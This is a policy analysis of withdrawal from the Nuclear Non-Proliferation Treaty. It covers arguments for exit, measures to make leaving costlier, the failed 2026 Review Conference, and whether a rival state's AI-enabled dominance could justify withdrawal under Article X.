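A state that does not want nuclear weapons could also make a case for leaving. Pretorius and Sauer (2022), in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, argue that non-nuclear-weapon states may abandon the treaty to press the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. They limit the argument to countries not allied to a nuclear-weapon state, so South Korea could not use it.

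They use the political theorist David Beetham's three criteria for legitimacy: whether an arrangement is lawful, whether shared beliefs justify it, and whether those living under it show their consent by their actions. They think the NPT now does badly on all three.

Pretorius and Sauer report that most non-nuclear-weapon states regard the modernisation of nuclear arsenals as a material breach of Article VI. The nuclear-weapon states answer that they have far fewer warheads than before. Pretorius and Sauer also think the 2005 American agreement to supply India with civilian nuclear technology violates Article III.

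On shared beliefs, they argue that non-nuclear-weapon states accepted an unequal treaty because they expected the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. In 1995, under heavy American pressure, the non-nuclear-weapon states agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for further promises, giving up the chance to make each extension depend on progress on disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states then failed to keep many of the promises they made in 1995, 2000 and 2010.

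Pretorius and Sauer cite the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, as evidence of withdrawn consent. The treaty, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017, forbids all its members to have nuclear weapons, with no exception for the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Pretorius and Sauer see it as a partial exit from the NPT by states that have formally stayed.

They conclude that the NPT has failed for long enough to justify leaving. They imagine a large group of states withdrawing together, all complying with their safeguards and bound by the ban treaty or a regional one. Nobody could plausibly accuse such a group of wanting the bomb, so the stigma of the exit would fall on the nuclear-armed states.

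Pretorius and Sauer treat this exit as lawful without testing it closely against Article X. Disarmament is part of the treaty's subject matter, and Sweden suggested in the 1960s that blatant disregard for it might come to count as an extraordinary event. But the group would have to cite a definite event, such as the collapse of an arms control treaty, because decades of slow progress are not one.

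Each government would also have to decide that its own supreme interests were in jeopardy. It could argue that a nuclear war would devastate countries far from the fighting, but that was equally true when it joined the treaty, so it would have to show that the danger had grown. If it left mainly to gain leverage and did not believe its survival was at stake, it would fail even Joyner's test of sincerity.

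### Would the ban treaty be enough?

Pretorius and Sauer expect most of the departing states to remain without nuclear weapons under the ban treaty. They say these states could tie their safeguards agreements to the ban treaty, since the existing ones would lapse on exit. Each government would have to arrange this with the IAEA before its exit took effect to avoid a gap in safeguards.

The ban treaty also has an exit clause, Article 17, which repeats the NPT's language about extraordinary events and supreme interests. The notice period is twelve months, and a state at war when it expires must stay in the treaty until the war ends. Leaving the ban treaty would therefore take longer than leaving the NPT, but a state would still decide for itself whether its reasons were sufficient.

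The retired Brazilian diplomat Sergio Duarte objects that states leaving the NPT would give up Article VI, the only legal commitment to disarm that the five nuclear-weapon states have made. Pretorius and Sauer answer that states that stay help to legitimise those five states' arsenals. Article VI has achieved so little that losing it might not matter much.

Duarte's other objection, that a collapse of the NPT could lead to more proliferation, is harder to answer. The ban treaty binds only its members, and none of the nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have South Korea, Japan or Iran. If mass departures destroyed the NPT, the countries that had left in protest would still be bound by the ban treaty, while those most able to build a bomb would lose their main legal restraint. The nuclear-weapon states would also no longer be bound by Article I, which forbids them to help others get nuclear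 weapons.

Pretorius and Sauer admit that some states might acquire weapons, but they blame the NPT's loss of legitimacy, not the exit. Even if they are right, that would be little comfort to the neighbours of a newly armed state.

The best reason not to leave the NPT is that states can belong to both it and the ban treaty. A member of both accepts the ban on its own weapons and keeps the NPT's limits on everyone else. The ban treaty's supporters appear to prefer this. They present their treaty as a way of carrying out Article VI of the NPT, and its first Review Conference was due to meet in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, according to Asagiri (2026), in *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*.

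### Friends and adversaries

Kelly (2025), in *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation*, thinks the United States might punish South Korea less than Iran for leaving the treaty. The United States routinely tries to coerce illiberal states, but it accommodated Britain, France, Israel and India when they built nuclear weapons, and it dropped its sanctions on India less than three years after the 1998 tests. Kelly argues that liberal democracies regard threats against one another as illegitimate. A coerced ally could also retaliate by restricting American bases or refusing to help against China.

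These precedents are imperfect because none of the four states had to leave the NPT. Britain and France are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, and Israel and India never joined it. The United States has also pressured friends, including Taiwan, Park's South Korea and West Germany. Taiwan and South Korea were dictatorships at the time, which fits Kelly's theory, but West Germany was a democracy.

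The IAEA's Board has been lenient with South Korea before. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated some plutonium without telling the agency. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance, so it did not report the matter to the Security Council. Goldschmidt, then the agency's safeguards chief, later argued that political considerations had played a dominant role in the decision.

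Different treatment would sometimes be fair. If South Korea gave three months' notice and admitted inspectors until the last day, it would have behaved much better than North Korea did in 2003 and would deserve a milder response. Lind and Press rely partly on such differences, since they want South Korea to act legally and explain itself. But they also expect leniency because South Korea is a valued partner, and that would be a double standard. Iran could follow the same procedure and cite the bombing of its cities, but Washington would not shield it from sanctions.

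Leniency towards South Korea would make it easier for other states to leave. Governments that accepted its reasons would be conceding that a neighbour's arsenal is sufficient grounds for withdrawal, and Japan could then use the same argument. The think tank's 2025 survey suggested that if either country went nuclear, support for doing the same could rise quickly in the other. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told CBS News in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow suit as soon as possible. He did not mention the NPT, but an Iranian test would give him a more definite event to cite than South Korea has now.

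Whether a state was punished for leaving would also depend more openly on whether a permanent member of the Security Council protected it. If the United States vetoed sanctions on South Korea, much as China and Russia shielded North Korea in 2003, it could hardly ask them to approve sanctions on the next state to leave. A government planning to withdraw would then have more reason to worry about its standing with a permanent member than about its legal case.

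The United States could avoid that precedent by punishing South Korea as harshly as it would an adversary. Kelly cites Nicholas Miller's finding that American threats of sanctions work best on countries with close military and economic ties to the United States, so the threat alone might keep South Korea in the treaty. But if South Korea left anyway, sanctions could break the alliance and leave it facing North Korea alone, with a stronger reason to build the bomb.

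## How could leaving be made costlier?

Since North Korea's exit, governments and former officials have proposed many ways to increase the consequences of leaving the NPT. Some would keep inspectors in place after a state leaves, others would let suppliers take back the nuclear technology they sold it, and the most ambitious would have the Security Council decide in advance how to respond to a withdrawal. Almost none of these proposals are binding. They would put real pressure on a country that depends on imported nuclear technology, but would have had little effect on North Korea. The 2026 Review Conference ended without adopting even the mildest of them.

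### Why inspections can end with membership

The comprehensive safeguards agreements that Article III requires normally lapse when a state leaves the treaty. Inspectors then lose their legal right to enter, even though the uranium they were counting is still there.

Before the NPT, the IAEA used narrower safeguards agreements covering particular items, such as one reactor, its fuel and the plutonium made in it. As Ford explains, these agreements do not depend on treaty membership. The agency still applies them in India, Israel and Pakistan. A state that accepts comprehensive safeguards normally suspends any older agreement rather than ending it, so the older one should apply again if the comprehensive one lapses.

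The older agreements cover very little in the countries that matter most. North Korea signed one in 1977 for a small research reactor that the Soviet Union had supplied. It did not cover the larger reactor and the plutonium plant at Yongbyon, which made the material for North Korea's bombs. Iran built its enrichment plants while it was a party to the treaty, under comprehensive safeguards alone, so no older agreement would cover them if Iran left.

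### Answering for earlier breaches

The mildest proposal is to declare that a state that leaves remains responsible for violations it committed as a party. In 2004 the High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of former leaders and ministers appointed by the UN Secretary-General, said the Security Council should hold such a state responsible. France made a similar proposal that year, as did Japan and the United States in 2005.

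Under the law of treaties, a state that withdraws is already responsible for breaches it committed while a member, so no new law is needed. A declaration restating this would mainly make it harder for a government to claim that leaving had ended its responsibility. It would not create a court to hear the case or a penalty to impose. North Korea was legally responsible for its safeguards breaches throughout, yet the Security Council did not impose sanctions until it tested a bomb. If Iran left, the IAEA Board's June 2025 finding of non-compliance would still stand, and governments could cite it to justify sanctions, as they can now.

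### Inspection as soon as notice arrives

The High-Level Panel also proposed that a notice of withdrawal should "prompt immediate verification" of the state's compliance, if necessary on the Security Council's orders. Inspectors keep their legal right of access during the three-month notice period. If they found hidden material, other governments would have good evidence that the state's stated reasons for leaving were a pretext.

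The IAEA could start by requesting a special inspection, which it already has the power to do. If the departing state refused, only the Security Council could order it to comply, and a permanent member could veto the order. The 2005 American paper proposed only a prompt Council meeting and talks with the departing state, neither of which a veto could prevent.

North Korea gave notice in 1993 because the agency had asked for a special inspection, so a second request is unlikely to have changed its decision. When it announced its withdrawal in 2003, the inspectors had already been gone for ten days. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites since June 2025. A government that plans to build a weapon will probably shut inspectors out before it gives notice, or on the same day.

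The measure would be more useful with a state that has nothing to hide. A South Korean government that wanted others to accept its reasons for leaving could invite inspectors on the first day of the three-month notice period. If such invitations became normal, a refusal would look more suspicious, and other governments would have most of that period to respond.

### Safeguards that outlast membership

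Germany proposed in 2004 that all nuclear equipment, technology and know-how a state obtained because of its NPT membership should stay under safeguards and in peaceful use forever. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, the European Union's 25 members agreed in 2005 that this should apply to everything a state had "developed for peaceful purposes", which would include plants it built without foreign help.

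Bunn and Timerbaev agree with the EU, arguing that a state that acquires facilities while promising, through its NPT membership, to use them peacefully should have to keep that promise. This is a good moral argument, but it does not revive a safeguards agreement that has expired under its own terms. Bunn and Rhinelander add that, because the NPT requires safeguards on nuclear exports, suppliers might themselves be in violation if a customer left the treaty and used their goods to make weapons.

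Ford suggests that each non-nuclear-weapon state agree with the IAEA that, if it left the treaty, older-style safeguards would replace the comprehensive ones and continue indefinitely. This would not require amending the NPT, but each state would have to consent, and a government that wanted to keep the option of leaving without safeguards could refuse. Exporters could respond by refusing to sell it nuclear goods.

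Such an agreement would still have been in force after April 2003, so North Korea would have violated it each time it extracted plutonium after that date. The IAEA could have said so without deciding whether North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was valid. However, the agreement would not have brought inspectors back to Yongbyon.

Iran would lose more from a fallback agreement, because without one, leaving the treaty would let it lawfully keep inspectors out. With one, Iran would still have to account to the agency for its uranium enriched to 60 percent. However, Iran has no reason to sign such an agreement now. A fallback agreement works best if a state accepts it when it first buys a reactor, long before it thinks of leaving.

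### Taking back what suppliers sold

A right of return lets a supplier demand its nuclear exports back. Two governments can include it in their agreement for the sale of a reactor or fuel without anyone else's approval, but it binds only customers that have accepted it. American law has long required nuclear cooperation agreements to include this right, which applies if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.

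The fullest recent proposal for a right of return is in paragraph 97 of *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), from the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states. It would have the conference encourage all exporters to require this right. A supplier could then take back the equipment and material it had supplied, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium made with them, if the customer ended or withdrew from its safeguards agreement or if the IAEA's Board found the customer in non-compliance.

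Some proposals allow for cases where a supplier cannot take its goods back. A reactor that has run for years, for example, is radioactive and set in concrete. Japan therefore spoke in 2005 of "return or neutralization". The EU wanted a departing state to stop using imported plants at once and freeze them, so that they could later be dismantled or returned under IAEA supervision.

All of this assumes the departing state will cooperate, or that somebody will force it to. A government that has left the treaty to build a bomb is unlikely to ship its fuel back. The supplier can still cut off new fuel, spare parts and technical help, which would eventually stop an imported power station but not a weapons programme that uses local supplies.

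North Korea had almost nothing that suppliers could usefully have demanded back. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that its plutonium came from a reactor copied from a British one whose design was public, and that the uranium probably came largely from its own mines. The Soviet Union had trained North Korean scientists and supplied the research reactor before North Korea joined the NPT. The two power reactors promised in 1994 would have given suppliers some leverage, but the consortium building them never finished.

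Experts organised by Stanford and Princeton universities proposed a broader rule. It would bar a departing state from making weapons with any fissile material or production plant it had acquired while a party, whether it imported the plant or built it. The rule would have covered North Korea's plutonium plant, which the country finished after joining. But the Security Council would have to enforce the rule, and it did not act in 2003.

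In Iran, a recall would affect the Bushehr power station, but the main danger is the enrichment plants. Russia could stop fuelling Bushehr, which it supplies under an agreement to take the used fuel back. Iran developed the enrichment plants from designs and parts it bought on the black market, so no lawful supplier can ask for those back.

The right of return would therefore work best against a country that, like South Korea, has a large nuclear industry, foreign fuel and friendly suppliers.

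### A resolution adopted in advance

Pierre Goldschmidt, the IAEA's former safeguards chief, wanted the Security Council to make withdrawal less attractive. In a January 2020 paper, which Ford summarises, he proposed a binding Council resolution that would name no country and apply to future cases.

The resolution would give the IAEA wider inspection powers in any state found to be breaking its safeguards agreement. If a state left the treaty, its enrichment plants and other sensitive facilities would stay under "irreversible" safeguards, and it could not use previously safeguarded material or plants to make weapons. The Security Council would also declare in advance that any withdrawal threatens international peace, a finding it must make before using Chapter VII. Goldschmidt offered a narrower alternative, in which the declaration would apply only if the IAEA had already found the state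 in violation.

Bunn and Rhinelander had made a similar suggestion in 2005, citing Resolution 1540 of 2004 as a precedent. In that resolution, the Council ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, without waiting for a particular crisis. Some governments disliked it because it let fifteen countries make law for everyone else, and they would probably object to a resolution on treaty withdrawal for the same reason.

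If the Security Council adopted binding rules before a state tried to withdraw, a permanent member could no longer protect that state just by vetoing a resolution, as China could for North Korea in 2003. Had such rules already existed then, lifting them would have required a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed. Permanent members might also find it easier to vote for a rule before they know which friendly state it will hurt.

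The effect would depend on what the Council puts in the resolution. An order to keep safeguards in place could take effect automatically. But if the resolution only declared a threat to the peace and left the penalties for later, the Council would have to vote again to impose them, and a permanent member could veto them.

The snapback of sanctions on Iran in 2025 shows the limits of even an automatic rule. Russia and China could not veto it, but they refused to accept the result. They could likewise refuse to enforce a departing state's duties, even if Goldschmidt's resolution made those duties clear.

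The choice between his two versions would have mattered in North Korea's case. North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, about three weeks before the Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. The narrower rule would not have covered that notice, though it would have covered the 2003 announcement. It might even encourage a state under investigation to leave before the Board votes.

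Either version would cover Iran, which the Board found in non-compliance in June 2025. But the resolution would add less for Iran, because the restored UN resolutions already restrict its nuclear work and would still bind it after it left the treaty. Russia and China dispute that those resolutions are back in force, so a new one they had voted for would at least settle the point.

### What is binding so far

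| Document | What it says about withdrawal | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Panel, 2004 | Hold the state responsible for past breaches; inspect as soon as it gives notice | Advice to the UN |
| EU common approach, 2005 | Keep safeguards on everything; freeze imported plants, then dismantle or return them | Position shared by 25 governments |
| US working paper, 2005 | Hold a prompt Security Council meeting; hold the state responsible for past breaches | Proposal, not adopted |
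| Security Council Resolution 1887, 2009 | Encourages a right of return; urges exporters to require lasting safeguards | Creates no duty for exporters |
| Review Conference, 2010 | Records many states' support for responsibility after exit, and the option of return clauses | The president's summary, not an agreed commitment |
| Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, 2026 | Responsibility for past breaches; safeguards after exit; right of return | Proposal, not adopted |

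The 2005 Review Conference reached no consensus on any substantive matter, so it did not adopt the European and American ideas. The 2010 conference did adopt a plan of 64 actions, but none of them dealt with withdrawal. The discussion of Article X appears in a separate review of the treaty that the conference president issued on his own responsibility.

These ideas have advanced furthest in Resolution 1887, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in September 2009, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Council affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for earlier breaches, and undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. But the measures for exporters are voluntary. The Council only "encouraged" them to obtain a right of return and "urged" them to insist on safeguards that would continue if the customer ended its agreement. More than a decade later,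 Ford called the resolution the sole exception to a record of inaction.

The twelve states' 2026 paper shows that the debate had moved little. Its paragraph on the right of return repeats the one in Resolution 1887 almost word for word. Paragraph 94 says states should discourage withdrawal, and paragraph 95 covers past violations and continuing safeguards. Paragraph 96 says leaving does not alter a state's other legal obligations or political commitments, including those on nuclear goods and scientific information it had already acquired. The paper does not propose inspection on notice, frozen plants or a role for the Security Council. Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, which had backed the tougher European position in 2005, were among the twelve.

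A right of return becomes binding once a customer accepts it in a contract or treaty with its supplier. Exporters can therefore insist on one without waiting for the Council or a Review Conference, but a buyer that disliked the clause could go to a less demanding seller. Suppliers already differed over another condition when Ford wrote. Only the United States and Japan refused to supply countries that had not accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and he criticised China, France, Russia and South Korea for not doing the same.

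### Is this rewriting the treaty?

Russia told the 2005 conference that it wanted to make states more accountable for a decision to withdraw, and that "political measures and procedures" could help. But it added that these must not amount to revising the treaty. The NPT has its own amendment procedure, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

Ford partly shares this concern, although he wants states to face greater consequences for withdrawing. States ratified a treaty with an exit clause, and he thinks it somewhat unfair to change the terms afterwards.

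The objection is strong against Germany's 2004 proposal that the parties agree that a state could not withdraw while it was violating the treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander supported this, but Article X contains no such condition, and adding one would narrow the right to withdraw. The objection is much weaker against a right of return, since the customer agrees to the clause when it buys the goods and can still leave the treaty. Goldschmidt's resolution falls between these cases. It would leave Article X alone and rely on the Council's powers under the UN Charter, but it would still give every non-nuclear-weapon state a duty that the NPT's negotiators did not include.

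### Who would bear the cost?

Most of these measures would burden only non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States or Russia could leave the treaty without losing the plants and materials that sustain its arsenal, and could veto any Security Council action against it. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, regard the NPT as unfair because the five nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed. According to Ford, these members see any new obstacle to leaving as a way to lock them into an unequal bargain.

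His reply is that non-nuclear-weapon states benefit most from the treaty, because it keeps their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. Supporters of the measures have also offered to limit them to states that have broken the treaty, but Ford reports that this has not won over the Non-Aligned Movement. The limit would help, but it cannot remove the unfairness, because the IAEA's Board does not rule on whether the five nuclear-weapon states have kept their promise to negotiate disarmament.

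Still, Non-Aligned countries are less united than Ford suggests. Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates belong to the movement and backed the 2026 paper. Türkiye also backed it, though Ford lists it among the countries whose leaders might want to keep withdrawal easy.

A related complaint is that a right of return puts a condition on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which Article IV protects. Iran told the 2026 conference that it rejected any such conditions (United Nations, 2026). But Article IV does not oblige any particular country to sell a reactor, and a seller that may refuse the sale can reasonably ask for its goods back if the buyer leaves the treaty.

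### Working around the veto

Ford doubts that the Security Council will adopt anything like Goldschmidt's plan, because he thinks Russia and China do not want to make it too hard for Iran or North Korea to leave. Both countries accepted non-binding language in 2009, when they voted for Resolution 1887. Russia has since moved closer to North Korea, which makes a binding text look less likely.

He therefore wants like-minded governments to act together outside the Council. They would announce in advance that they would respond firmly to any withdrawal that threatened the peace. Their laws would automatically impose sanctions on a state that left after violating the treaty, and their nuclear exports would carry return clauses. The United States and its allies could also agree that a hostile state's withdrawal was grounds for asking the alliance for help.

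No permanent member could veto such a plan, but its effect would depend on how much the withdrawing state traded with these countries. North Korea had little trade with the West to lose in 2003. The United States already restricts most trade with Iran, so Iran's leaders would worry more about what China and Russia did. Automatic sanctions would hurt South Korea far more, and its allies might then want an exception. Even a severe penalty might not deter a government that fears for its survival.

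Ford also wants to reduce the reasons for leaving. He argues that the United States should keep its promises of protection credible, and that its allies should spend enough on defence, so that no ally feels it needs its own bomb. This would probably do more than a return clause to keep a country like South Korea in the treaty, because it addresses the fear that would drive such a country out. These measures offer nothing to Iran, which fears the United States itself.

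### How the 2026 Review Conference ended

The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The previous two had failed over other disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

This time the president, Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft on 6 May, in the second week, because he wanted to leave more time for bargaining. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Clock Ticks Down* that the 2022 conference had no comparable draft until its final week.

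Paragraphs 81 and 82 of that first draft covered withdrawal. Japan welcomed them for holding states responsible for violations committed before they left. Cameroon supported them as drafted because they restated that earlier obligations remain in effect, and Canada asked the conference to keep them. As these delegates described it, the text restated existing law and resembled the mildest parts of the twelve-state paper. Cameroon supported it even though Cameroon belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement and spent much of the same meeting complaining about export restrictions.

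The later drafts were much shorter. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the third draft had 93 numbered operative paragraphs and the fourth, of 21 May, had 45. Its account of the cuts covers disarmament, Ukraine and Iran but does not mention withdrawal. The final draft was eight pages long.

The passage on Iran became harsher as the document got shorter. The third version included support for a "diplomatic solution" and a request that Iran cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (United Nations, 2026) records that on 18 May the United States asked for references to the IAEA Board's resolutions and to five Security Council resolutions. In the next version, Viet replaced the diplomatic wording with a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

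Taken literally, that sentence went further than the NPT, whose ban on acquiring nuclear weapons would no longer bind Iran if it validly withdrew. By accepting the word "never", Iran would have made a political promise that would outlast its membership in the treaty. The dispute over Iran was therefore partly about withdrawal, even though the sentence did not mention Article X.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the Iran paragraph was the only one in the last draft still in brackets, which mark text that governments have not agreed on. On 22 May Viet announced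 there was no consensus and did not put the document forward for adoption. He said no single state had blocked it.

Sethi and Samudra observe that many people quickly blamed the Iran paragraph for the failure. Viet called it "a very important reason" but said that other sections had caused difficulties too. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. They had also weakened a plan for other parties to question them about their arsenals. In the last draft, the plan covered only the next review cycle, and the questioning would take place in a "private plenary". Non-nuclear-weapon states had little reason to fight for what remained, or to let governments that were avoiding their own commitments attach new consequences to withdrawal.

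Nobody blamed the withdrawal paragraphs for the failure. If the conference had adopted the first draft's version of them, it would have been the first Review Conference to agree on which obligations a state still has after it leaves the treaty. Iran would then have found it harder to argue that withdrawing ended its responsibility for earlier breaches. But it could still have left on three months' notice, and inspectors would still have lost their right of access once its withdrawal took effect.

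## Could AI-enabled domination count as an extraordinary event?

AI-enabled domination could count as an extraordinary event if a rival's lead in AI had already undermined the nuclear protection that a state relied on when it agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. The state would have a much weaker case if it only expected such a lead, or if the rival was using AI to put economic pressure on it. No government or scholar seems to have argued that AI developments could justify leaving the NPT, so this section applies the treaty's text to a case its negotiators never discussed.

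### What is feared

AI-enabled domination means a state's ability, gained through a lead in AI, to impose its will on others that cannot resist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of it. Under "subnuclear dominance", the leading state could overpower others by means short of nuclear war, but a nuclear-armed country could still deter an attack on itself. Under a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, so nobody could deter it.

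*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how a country might dominate others using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If only one country had AGI, it could use it to design new missiles, fly millions of combat drones and attack its opponents' cyber defences. It would then probably win any conventional war. To overturn nuclear deterrence, it would also have to find and disable an opponent's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has predicted that superintelligent AI could do this with better sensors and billions of tiny drones.

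Goldstein and Salib are not sure he is right. Many American warheads are on submarines deep in the ocean, and physics limits how much an enemy can learn from engine noise that has travelled through churning seawater. The weapons do not connect to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also predicts that nuclear deterrence will hold, because even an attack planned by superintelligence would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues instead that nuclear weapons only delay domination, and that a nuclear-armed state without comparable AI would eventually lose its power too.

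A disarming attack might also achieve less than people fear. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that powerful states often struggle to turn military superiority into the political results they want, and that AGI would not remove this difficulty. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others.

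Countries without nuclear weapons have more to fear, because a rival could dominate them even if it couldn't overcome a nuclear deterrent. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could do if the United States came to produce, say, 99 percent of the world's output. Its main advice is to secure access to the best AI systems, but it also recommends maintaining the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Britain has that ability, but Japan and South Korea could lawfully acquire it only by leaving the NPT.

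### How AI has entered the NPT debate

Diplomats already discuss AI at NPT meetings, but not as a reason to leave the treaty. In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2025) found these discussions "vague and overarching" and suggested starting with an uncontroversial topic, such as how AI could help IAEA inspectors. Before the 2026 Review Conference, the UN's disarmament research institute held a briefing on AI and the treaty's three main aims (UNIDIR, *The nuclear–AI nexus*, 2026).

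People who study AI governance tend to treat the NPT as a model for controlling AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) proposes a ban on superintelligence and cites the NPT as a precedent.

Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, comes closest to this question. She warns that AI and other new technologies could put some states at such a disadvantage that they rely more on nuclear weapons, and could make existing arsenals easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Her main examples, Russia and China, already have nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear-weapon state that turned to nuclear weapons for the same reasons would first have to withdraw from the treaty.

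### An ally's arsenal that no longer works

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state depends on an ally's nuclear weapons for its defence. A hostile power then shows that its AI systems can find and disable most of that ally's arsenal, and the state gives notice of withdrawal.

This would almost certainly be an extraordinary event. It would count even if people had been predicting such a breakthrough for years, since, as Evans points out, the event does not have to be unforeseeable. It would also endanger the state's supreme interests, since the state would have lost its main defence against a hostile power.

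The subject-matter condition is harder to meet, because the event involves no new nuclear-armed state and no breach of the treaty. On the narrowest reading, the condition covers only the spread of nuclear weapons, and the notice might fail. But if Rusk was right that the end of NATO could justify withdrawal, the notice should pass, because an AI system that disabled the ally's weapons would remove the same protection.

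Hatz's review gives another argument for this link, citing a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues. They think the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from getting them. If so, a country that used AI to escape this vulnerability would remove one of those conditions. However, this is a claim about history, and the treaty's text does not mention mutual vulnerability.

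The state's biggest problem would be proving the danger. Only the ally would know how well its submarines and missiles could survive an attack, and it would have strong reason to deny that they were vulnerable. The rival might also keep its abilities secret. The state could then be right about the danger but unable to give the factual grounds that Aust thinks Article X requires.

A nuclear-weapon state could cite the same event if its own arsenal were at risk, but it would have less reason to withdraw, because the NPT does not stop it from building more weapons or hiding them better. Leaving would mainly free it to give nuclear weapons to its allies, which Article I forbids.

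### An ally that might not fight

A rival's lead in AI could also make the ally less willing to use its nuclear weapons to defend another state, even if those weapons remained intact. This could happen with only subnuclear dominance, so it doesn't depend on the disputed claim that AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal.

According to Goldstein and Salib, a country can credibly threaten nuclear war only over something worth the risk of nuclear retaliation. American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. If the United States lost the race to AGI, they argue, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

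The United States has a stronger commitment to defend its formal allies than to defend Ukraine or the South China Sea, but an opponent's lead in AI would make that commitment less credible too. At present, the United States might be able to defend an ally with conventional forces. If an opponent with better AI could quickly defeat those forces, the United States would have to choose between abandoning the ally and starting a nuclear war. The ally would have good reason to be unsure which the United States would choose.

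Rusk's example, the dissolution of NATO, also supports this notice because it concerns the loss of a nuclear-armed protector. But NATO would dissolve on a particular date, whereas confidence in an ally usually fades over years. South Koreans already doubt the American promise to defend them but cannot point to the day it failed. The state would need to cite a more definite event, such as the ally withdrawing its troops after a threat from the rival, or standing aside while the rival conquered another country the ally had promised to defend.

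### Coercion by economic, cyber or conventional means

A state might be able to dominate others without interfering with any country's nuclear arrangements. It could cut a country off from advanced AI and ruin its industries, shut down its banks and power grid with cyberattacks, or threaten to invade with drones that the country could not stop. Any of these could count as an extraordinary event, and the worst would plainly endanger a country's survival.

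Economic measures such as an AI embargo would generally fail the subject-matter condition. Evans doubts that even the severe sanctions the United States imposed on Iran after 2018 were related to the subject matter of the NPT, although he thinks they could threaten Iran's supreme interests. An AI embargo that did similar damage would face the same objection.

The state could also argue more broadly that a threatened invasion might be related to the treaty's subject matter even if it involved no nuclear weapons. Evans notes that all arms control treaties, including the NPT, are connected with security, and the treaty's preamble refers to the duty not to threaten or use force. But this argument is too broad. Den Dekker and Coppen, whom Evans cites, take a state's "supreme interests" to mean its security interests. If anything that affected security were also related to the subject matter, the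 clause would impose the same condition twice, and "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" would exclude almost nothing.

The withdrawal notice would be stronger if the coercion had a nuclear element. A cyberattack on a safeguarded nuclear plant or an ultimatum backed by a nuclear threat would relate to the treaty in much the same way as the bombing of Iran's sites.

A coerced government would therefore be tempted to cite a minor nuclear incident and leave out its real reason. Shaker thought such a mismatch likely. Nielsen and Simpson quote his view that it is hard to imagine a state deciding to end the treaty strictly because of matters affecting the treaty's subject. A state can have mixed motives and still give an honest notice. But if the economic damage was the real reason and the nuclear incident an excuse, the state would fail Joyner's test, which forbids pretexts.

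### Secret weapons programmes that inspectors miss

AI could also make it easier for a state to hide a nuclear weapons programme. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this as a race between concealment and detection. They subtract the world's ability to detect a programme from a state's ability to hide one:

Relative advantage = ability to conceal − ability to detect

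Allison and Herzog start concealment at 20 and detection at 50, and subtract detection from concealment to get −30. A negative score means detection is ahead, which they think is probably still true. The numbers are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog are interested in how the gap might change. Commercial AI steadily improves the tools available for concealment, whereas governments tend to improve detection in bursts, after a crisis exposes a weakness. AI also helps inspectors, for example by searching satellite images, so Allison and Herzog do not predict which side will win.

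Each non-nuclear-weapon state gives up nuclear weapons partly because inspections are supposed to show that its neighbours have done the same. If inspections can no longer show this, the problem directly concerns Article III, and a state that gave notice of withdrawal over it would meet the subject-matter condition on even the narrowest reading of the treaty.

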